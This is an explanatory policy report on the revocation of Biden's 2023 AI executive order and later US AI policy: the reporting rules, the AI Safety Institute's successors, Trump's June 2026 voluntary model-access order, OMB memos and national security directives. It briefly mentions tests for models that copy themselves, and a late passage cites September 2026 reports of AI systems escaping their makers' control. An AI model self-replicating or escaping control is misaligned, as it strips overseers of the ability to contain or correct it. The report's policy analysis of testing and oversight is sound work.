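# The Revocation of Executive Order 14110 and Later Assessments of Biden's AI Policy

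## What the 2023 order did and how it was revoked

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It was the broadest action the US federal government had taken on artificial intelligence (AI). Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of returning to office. By then federal agencies had produced rules, guidance, agreements and new offices to carry it out. The Trump administration later ended some of these, rewrote or renamed others, and revived a few of the ideas in another form. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI models. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the Congressional Research Service.

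An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). An order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president. A valid order stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office. The next president can revoke it with another order, without consulting Congress, unless Congress has written its terms into statute.

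Presidents have repeatedly revoked and restored some executive orders. Richards gives the example of a notice about union membership that federal contractors had to post. George H. W. Bush required it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress never wrote Biden's AI order into law, so a later president could revoke it too.

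### What Biden ordered

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register. Biden organized it around eight aims: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. The safety and security section had 27 requirements.

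Most of the order's tasks had deadlines counted from the day it was signed. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity. The Defense and Homeland Security departments had 180 days to try out AI tools for finding flaws in government software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems. A new White House council of 28 senior officials coordinated the work. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators, which are less under the president's control, so Biden could only encourage them to take part.

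Very little of the order bound anyone outside government. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to the government. Nobody needed a license to build or release a model, and the main duty for those outside government was reporting. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Department collect information from developers of the most powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters. He also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

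### From a rally in Iowa to the party platform

Trump promised to get rid of the order about a month after Biden signed it, at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on December 2, 2023 (Barton, 2023, *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*). "When I'm reelected, I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order," he said, and in the same sentence he promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reports both the pledge and Trump's claim that Biden's homeland security secretary had used AI for censorship.

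The order had little to do with censorship. Defense One noted in *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* that the order did not address social media moderation, apart from a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content.

The pledge became party policy in July 2024, when the Republican Party (2024) included it in its platform, which had two sentences on AI. In the first, the party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas." In the second, it offered "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" as a replacement, a statement of values with no program, agency or rule attached. When Defense One asked for more, the Republican National Committee gave no details about the AI policies it supported, and the Trump campaign did not reply.

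TIME dates the platform's adoption to June 8, 2024, apparently a mistake for July 8, the date on the platform itself. The Washington Times (2024) covered the document on July 8 and expected the convention to take it up the following week. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the first time in 40 years, Republicans drop national abortion ban* also reports that the committee acted that day. The convention delegates formally approved the platform on July 15, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*.

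The plank had supporters in the technology industry. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist who had endorsed Trump, read it aloud on a podcast and said it "sounds like a good plan to me," Fortune reported. He added that he and his business partner Marc Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute raised a more procedural complaint in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, where he objected to making AI law "by executive decree."

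### Two orders in four days

Trump carried out the promise in two steps. The first was the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), the rescission order of January 20. In it, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's actions, 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda, in a list lettered from (a) to (zzz) that takes up most of the order. The AI order is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The reasons Trump gave at the top of the order concern diversity programs, the border and climate policy. He gave none specific to AI, a term that appears only in the title of Biden's AI order.

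Trump also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House bodies, to review everything the government had done under the 78 actions and rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. He set no deadline for this review, but he gave the two directors 45 days, until March 6, 2025, to send him a list of further Biden orders to revoke and a list of replacements. The national security adviser had the same 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

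Trump left in force another AI order, which Biden had signed only that month to speed up the building of data centers and their power supply. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that Trump may have kept it because he wanted the AI sector to grow.

Trump took the second step on January 23 with Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It set out the AI policy that the first order lacked, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The phrase "human flourishing" came from the platform.

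He then gave the job of sorting through Biden's AI measures to three named officials. They were his assistant for science and technology, his national security adviser, and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a new post that went to the investor David Sacks. The procedure had four stages:

1. The three officials review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies took under the 2023 order.
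2. Together with the agencies, they identify any that conflict with the new policy or stand in its way.
3. The heads of the agencies "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allows.
4. Where an agency cannot finish at once, it grants every exemption the existing rules permit until it can.

Trump wanted the review to start immediately but set no end date. The order gave the same three officials 180 days, until July 22, 2025, to submit an AI action plan, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* described the review itself as lasting 180 days. Trump presented the plan publicly on July 23, according to Michigan Public's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025). The other deadline gave the White House Office of Management and Budget 60 days, until March 24, to revise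 two memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, but he later attributed the revocation to his January 23 order. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the Federal Register, he wrote that he had revoked Biden's policy "pursuant to Executive Order 14179," the January 23 order. That order opens with a line about revoking existing AI policies, but none of its operative sections revokes anything, and section 5 already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110."

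### What a revocation leaves standing

The second order was necessary because revoking an order frees officials from its instructions but does not cancel the work they finished while it was in force. How hard that work is to undo depends on its legal form.

Final rules are the hardest to remove. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how agencies regulate, repealing a rule also counts as rulemaking. The agency generally must publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, publish a final decision, and in most cases wait at least 30 days before the change takes effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes these steps and some ways to avoid them. Congress can strike down a recent rule by joint resolution, and a new president can usually halt a rule that is still in draft. According to the Congressional Research Service's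 *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, an agency may also skip the comment stage if it has "good cause," such as when comments would be impracticable.

Guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to use its powers, is much easier to undo. The agency can normally withdraw it without asking for public comments, but it still has to act to do so.

An agency may sign an agreement with a company or set up a new office because the president asked it to. If it did so under powers that Congress had given it, it keeps those powers after the request is withdrawn. Trump's two January orders both include a standard clause that preserves the "authority granted by law to an executive department or agency." A new president can tell the agency to end the agreement or close the office, but that is a separate decision from revoking the order.

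Suppose a president orders the Transportation Department to deal with delivery drones. The department issues a binding rule requiring lights on night flights, publishes a safety guide, signs a data-sharing agreement with a manufacturer and opens a small drone office under its existing powers. The order also requires a report to the White House, which the department has not yet written. If a new president revokes the order, the report is no longer due. The guide stays up until the department takes it down, which might take an afternoon. The agreement remains binding until either party ends it under its terms, and the office stays open until someone closes it. The lighting rule stays in force until the department completes a new rulemaking, which could take a year or more.

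This is why a president who wants to undo a predecessor's policy, and not only the order behind it, tends to also tell agencies to reverse what they did under that order. Richards notes that Obama did so in 2009, when he revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on regulation and told agencies in the same document to rescind the rules and guidelines that implemented them. Trump's instruction was more selective, requiring agencies to drop or change only what conflicted with his new policy. A Biden measure could therefore survive if reviewers found no conflict.

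### The first reactions

The Washington Times (2025) reported early praise for the revocation from industry and Trump's supporters, including Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency. He called it "a great move" and a defeat for "AI doomers & decels," slang for people who fear AI or want to slow it down. GZERO Media took the revocation as a sign that Trump would leave AI companies largely alone.

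Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Associated Press that agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies even before Trump signed the second order on January 23 (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*). He saw that order as a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. The rescission order did not call for a general freeze on AI work, but officials had little reason to continue tasks that nobody was now asking them to do.

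O'Brien and Parvini also reported an explanation that the rescission order had lacked. The administration said Biden had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies that develop and use AI. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, called the new order "backward looking" because agencies would now spend their time reviewing programs that she believed were already helping people. She said the public would learn at the 60-day deadline whose rights and safety the administration meant to protect.

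The Council on Foreign Relations judged that agencies had essentially completed the 2023 order's tasks, so its repeal had "little substantive impact" by itself. Harris and Jaikaran's tables of deadlines broadly support this. In the safety and security part, only two one-time deadlines fell after the repeal on January 20, 2025, one for security reviews of government data, due two days later, and one for guidance on labeling the government's own digital content, due that June. The larger loss was the reporting duty on AI developers, which was meant to continue indefinitely.

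What happened to the measures already completed depended on the review. The Council saw three possible outcomes. The administration might keep the measures that supported American leadership in AI and remove the burdens, repeal all the main measures and start again, or repeal them without replacing them. The Council also noted that Trump's new order did not mention the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's model-testing body.

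## Testing and reporting on the most advanced models

The reporting duty in Biden's order applied to any company building, or planning to build, a "dual-use foundation model," meaning a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The Commerce Department set out the details in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies had to report, on a continuing basis:

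- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from attack
- who owned and held a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, and what the company had done about them

The department wanted to see any tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, manipulate events, or copy itself.

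### The computing threshold

Developers cannot test a model before training it, so Biden added a provisional cutoff based on computing power. The duty applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

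Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the model afterward. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

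That is a little over a third of the threshold. The numbers are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released in 2024. To reach 10^26, a developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters with the same data, or about 42 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters.

No model released before the revocation is known to have exceeded the order's reporting threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first to do so was probably xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. But the reporting requirement also covered planned training, so companies could have had to report long before then.

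The Commerce Department started collecting information before it had a rule, sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most advanced models. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a proposal for a permanent system. Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that later fell outside the rule would still have to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

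Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the reliance on computing thresholds. These thresholds are easy to apply because a developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed them, but they measure how much computation is used to train a model rather than how dangerous it is.

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. The department had not issued a final rule by January 20, 2025, and none followed. According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal's two main legal bases were Biden's order and the Defense Production Act, so the revocation removed one of them.

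### Was this a proper use of the Defense Production Act?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act early in the Korean War. Opponents of Biden's approach argued that he was using a mobilization law to supervise a commercial technology in peacetime, and that Congress had never voted for this. The Act's wording gives their argument some support, since it lets the president demand information that is "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. The government therefore needs some link between each report and national defense, and that link is not obvious for a safety test on a chatbot.

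The Commerce Department's proposed rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense and defines national defense to include homeland security. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already use AI models. The department argued that to judge whether the military can rely on such products, the government has to know who is building the underlying models, how reliable the models are, and whether an enemy could disable or steal them.

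This works well for questions about ownership, reliability and security, but less well for tests of whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The department argued that the defense industry must prepare for enemies who use AI, but that reasoning could extend the Act to almost any technology an enemy might misuse. However, Biden asked only for information, and the proposed rule gave officials no power to block a release. No court ruled on the question.

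The department held this power under Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in 2012, not under Biden's AI order. Trump's rescission order did not revoke Obama's order, so a later president could send AI companies another survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

### The AI Safety Institute and its successors

Revoking the 2023 order did not close the AI Safety Institute, because the institute did not depend on it. The order does not mention the institute. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works under powers that Congress gave it. Some news reports, including *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026), wrongly trace the institute to the order.

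In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish test results, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not cover the other leading developers.

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety," but the testing continued. This is probably the clearest case of a Biden measure that survived under another name. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations,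 some on unreleased models, as Goldman reported from its press release.

The center survived, but with little money. Congress approved up to $10 million for it in January 2026, and even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered it underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad. The center also struggled to keep a director. In April officials dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after his appointment, and told reporters that nobody had told them about his appointment. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

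In June the White House issued a directive restricting the center, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The center also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

The Associated Press examined the center's independence on November 8, in a story ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The head of NIST was its acting director, and its budget was about one-eighth that of its British counterpart.

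Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center influence and money. The story contains no example of an altered finding, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. But outsiders cannot check unpublished reports for interference.

Some public work has continued through partners. In October, the company Scale released DualChem, a test of the chemistry risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the partnership's first benchmark.

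### How testing before release came back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The news "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington," according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms.

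On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order requiring companies to prove such models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug." Such an order would go further than Biden's, which required no proof of safety before release.

The draft that reached Trump was much milder. It invited companies to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 90 days, and it said it did not create any mandatory licensing. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on May 21, then canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

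Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who also pressed Trump to drop the draft. Trump's supporters were divided, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of the president's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

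Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but they took the drawbacks seriously. A 90-day wait is long in a market where, as one critic noted, developers had recently released six models in three months. They argued that the alternative was worse because officials would still seek access, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

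Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, without a ceremony. The main change cut the 90-day window to 30 days. Sacks won the shorter window and kept the system voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

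1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking and other cyber capabilities.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners."
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

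The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often described it as a review before public release. If a developer gives the partners a few weeks with the model before releasing it to everyone, the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

### The two orders compared

The law firm Freshfields compared the two orders in *Trump Executive Order on AI* (2026). The table draws on that comparison and on the texts of the orders.

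| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Eight policy areas; reports on biological, cyber and other dangers | Cybersecurity and national security; tests of cyber capabilities |
| Compulsion | Mandatory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary access |
| Who tests | Developers, who report their results; the AI Safety Institute by separate agreement | The government, through a classified process |
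| How models are selected | A public threshold of 10^26 operations | A classified threshold; the NSA director decides |

On paper, Trump's order is weaker than Biden's because companies can decline to take part. It also covers less than Biden's order, which addressed both hacking and help with making pathogens. The June 2026 process would not cover a model that was unusually good at helping people make pathogens but poor at hacking.

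The Trump order's method of selecting models is better in one respect, since it looks at what a model can do. A small model trained specifically to break into computers could fall below Biden's computing threshold and still qualify under Trump's test. But Trump's test is less predictable, because developers cannot tell which models it will cover. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but warned that officials could use the NSA director's discretion against companies they were fighting with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

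The order also moved responsibility from the Commerce Department to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, which lead the work. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing these models for two years.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not describe the contents or say who had seen them (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day officials went over it with companies. They planned to give the details only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Trump's order had made the test classified, but it neither required nor forbade publishing the framework.

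The companies with access include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. This worried smaller developers and their allies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Any rule about early access is a particular problem for open-source developers because they cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

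On September 2, Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for information about the framework. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed some of the unknowns, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

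### Has voluntary testing become licensing?

Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This clause leaves the government's other powers unchanged, so Freshfields overstated its effect in telling clients that it prohibits mandatory licensing.

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. Export controls limit what foreigners may receive, and they can apply even to foreign nationals inside the United States. The restriction on foreign access led to the models' removal from public use entirely. Fable later returned to the market, and Anthropic released a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

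Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned to release it to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

Conner had connected these events in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. He argues that officials now set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can use a model, and that companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been justified and that presidents may need this kind of power. But he objects that Congress never granted it and that nobody outside the government can review how officials use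 it.

The White House denies it is licensing anything. After the signing, it said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models." In July, an official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases by private companies. CNBC's report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), describes officials deciding which companies could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

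A license means a company needs permission and can expect trouble if it goes ahead without it. OpenAI's experience fits the need for permission, and Anthropic's suggests the trouble that can follow without it. "Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair name for what happened in June and July, but the evidence is incomplete. Nobody has shown that the Commerce Department was punishing Anthropic for refusing to cooperate, or that OpenAI acted out of fear. Two releases are also too few to show much about how officials handle others.

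Some AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called his improvised restrictions worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to Politico's reporting in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Biden's Commerce Department had published its draft rule and asked for comments, so companies could see the proposed requirements and object. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes Trump's order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing that ordinary process.

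In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were complying.

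## Government use of AI, chip exports and other measures

Biden's 2023 order dealt more with how federal agencies use AI than with how companies build it. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) carried out the part on agency use through two binding memos. On March 28, 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, set rules for using AI. That September, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, set rules for buying it.

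OMB issued the replacement memos on April 3, 2025, ten days after the deadline in Trump's January 23 order. They were *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22. In a White House statement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

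Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace OMB's AI memos to Biden's order and two acts of Congress, from 2020 and 2022. Revoking the order left both acts in place, so OMB still had to give agencies guidance on AI and could not simply scrap the old rules.

### What OMB kept and what it loosened

Much of Biden's system for managing the government's use of AI remains in place. Every agency must have a chief AI officer, publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses (the Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt), and apply minimum safeguards to risky uses. An agency that cannot meet the safeguards must stop using the AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) reports that at least 57 agencies had named chief AI officers by July 2024, so most of this system was already running when Trump took office.

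M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affects people's safety and AI that affects their rights. M-25-21 merges them into "high-impact AI," meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health. The new category covers nearly the same uses, though OMB removed election systems and many education tools from the list of uses that agencies must presume to be risky.

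Friedler and Selbst find the continuity more striking than the changes. Friedler contributed to Biden's memo while working in his White House, so she has some motive to see its influence as lasting. But Brookings reached the same conclusion, and the texts mostly support it.

Three less noticed changes give agencies more room:

- **More time.** Biden's safeguards took effect on December 1, 2024, seven weeks before he left office. The new memo gave agencies until April 3, 2026. (Brookings puts the deadline at April 15 because it misdates the memos.)
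- **Easier exemptions.** Under Biden, only the chief AI officer could decide that a use on the list was not actually risky, and only after a documented risk assessment. Now another "appropriate agency official" can decide this and notify the chief AI officer in writing.
- **Pilots.** Small, short trials no longer have to meet the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer approves them. Biden's memo encouraged pilots but did not exempt them when they involved real members of the public.

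Agencies can still waive individual safeguards, and they must publish a summary of each waiver. Brookings describes the publication requirement as new, but M-24-10 already included it.

### What happened to the rules on bias

The largest cuts concern discrimination and individual notice. Agencies no longer have to compare an AI system's accuracy across demographic groups, consult underserved communities, tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, or let them choose a human instead. OMB also dropped the chief AI officers' duty to promote equity.

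The new memo still requires impact assessments to cover possible effects on civil rights, and agencies must still monitor for results that may break civil rights laws. Friedler and Selbst point out that the new memo is about a third shorter than the old one, roughly 9,700 words against 14,700, which makes it hard to tell whether OMB cut some passages for policy reasons or only to save space. Saving space is a less convincing explanation for the cuts to notice and opt-out, since nothing else in the memo serves the same purpose.

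In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which addresses a different concern about bias. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December OMB told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts.

### One benefit claim under both sets of rules

If an agency uses AI to score disability claims and its staff reject most claims with low scores, both memos treat this as a risky use. They require the agency to test the system before using it, write an impact assessment, have someone who did not work on the system review it, train the staff and keep monitoring the results.

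Now suppose the agency receives 10,000 valid claims and the system wrongly gives 500 of them a failing score, an error rate of 5%. Of these claims, 9,000 come from the ethnic majority and 1,000 from a minority. The errors fall like this:

- majority: 360 of 9,000, or 4%
- minority: 140 of 1,000, or 14%

An agency that looks only at overall accuracy will see the 5% figure and may be satisfied. M-24-10 required the agency to compare the groups and to check whether data such as postal codes served as a proxy for ethnicity. If the gap amounted to unlawful discrimination that the agency could not fix, the agency had to stop using the system for decisions. Under M-25-21, a careful agency might still find the gap while monitoring for civil rights violations, but it has no specific duty to compare the groups.

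The old and new rules treat a claimant differently when an agency uses AI and wrongly rejects her claim. Under the old rules, the agency had to tell her that AI had contributed to the decision and how to contact someone about it. Where practicable, it also had to let her opt out of the AI and have a person handle the claim. Under the new rules, she can still get a human review and appeal "when appropriate." Other laws may entitle her to a written explanation, but the memo doesn't require the agency to mention the AI, so she may appeal without knowing that she should challenge a faulty score.

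She could not sue under either memo, because both govern only how agencies behave and create no rights for the public. The safeguards also would not apply if the AI merely summarized her file for a caseworker who then decided independently, because the AI's output would not be a principal basis for the decision.

Whether an AI use counts as high-impact therefore depends a lot on how agencies interpret "principal basis." M-25-21 presumes that AI used in federal hiring is high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

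### Buying AI

The purchasing rules changed less in substance, but the change left a six-month gap. Most of M-24-18 applied to contracts that agencies put out for bids from March 23, 2025, and OMB rescinded the memo eleven days later. Its replacement covers contracts put out for bids on or after September 30. Neither purchasing memo covered contracts put out for bids in between, although M-25-21 still governed how agencies used what they bought.

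Both memos aim to keep agencies from becoming dependent on one vendor. M-25-22 adds a policy of buying American AI where the law allows. It also requires contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on agencies' nonpublic data without consent. Brookings presents this ban as new, though M-24-10 had already urged agencies to consider one.

### Are agencies following the rules?

OMB published the 2025 inventory on April 14, 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half of the uses, 1,818, were in operation or being piloted.

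The growth is real but hard to measure. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 69% rather than 105%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. Agencies report their own uses, some are unsure what to include, and the lists leave out AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team. NASA's count alone rose from about 18 uses to 425. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the overall increase probably came from both better reporting and more use of AI, as well as from NASA.

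The inventories show even less about the safeguards. FedScoop found that agencies differ widely in how many of their uses they label high-impact. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that several parts of the Justice Department had not finished their required assessments when they filed their inventories, though they said the work was under way. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute complained that the department's descriptions made it very hard to tell how good the systems were or who was checking them.

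When the 2025 memos came out, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that they kept the core requirements "on paper" but it was unclear how faithfully agencies would apply them. Reporting a year later was patchy, which suggests the concern was reasonable.

### AI in national security

Neither set of OMB memos covers AI inside national security systems. The 2023 order called for a separate memorandum on those systems, and Biden signed it, as National Security Memorandum 25, on October 24, 2024. He told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and made the AI Safety Institute their main contact with private developers for voluntary model testing. A framework published with the memorandum banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from the president's decisions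 to launch nuclear weapons.

The memorandum outlasted the 2023 order by more than 16 months. Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026, three days after signing his order on frontier models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance," which would include the framework and its bans. In its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House accused Biden of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates."

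Trump told agencies to make the most advanced commercial models widely available to national security staff and to ensure that no company can disable or alter a system the military depends on without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year. The Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence are to standardize tests, with no role in the text for the Commerce Department's testing center.

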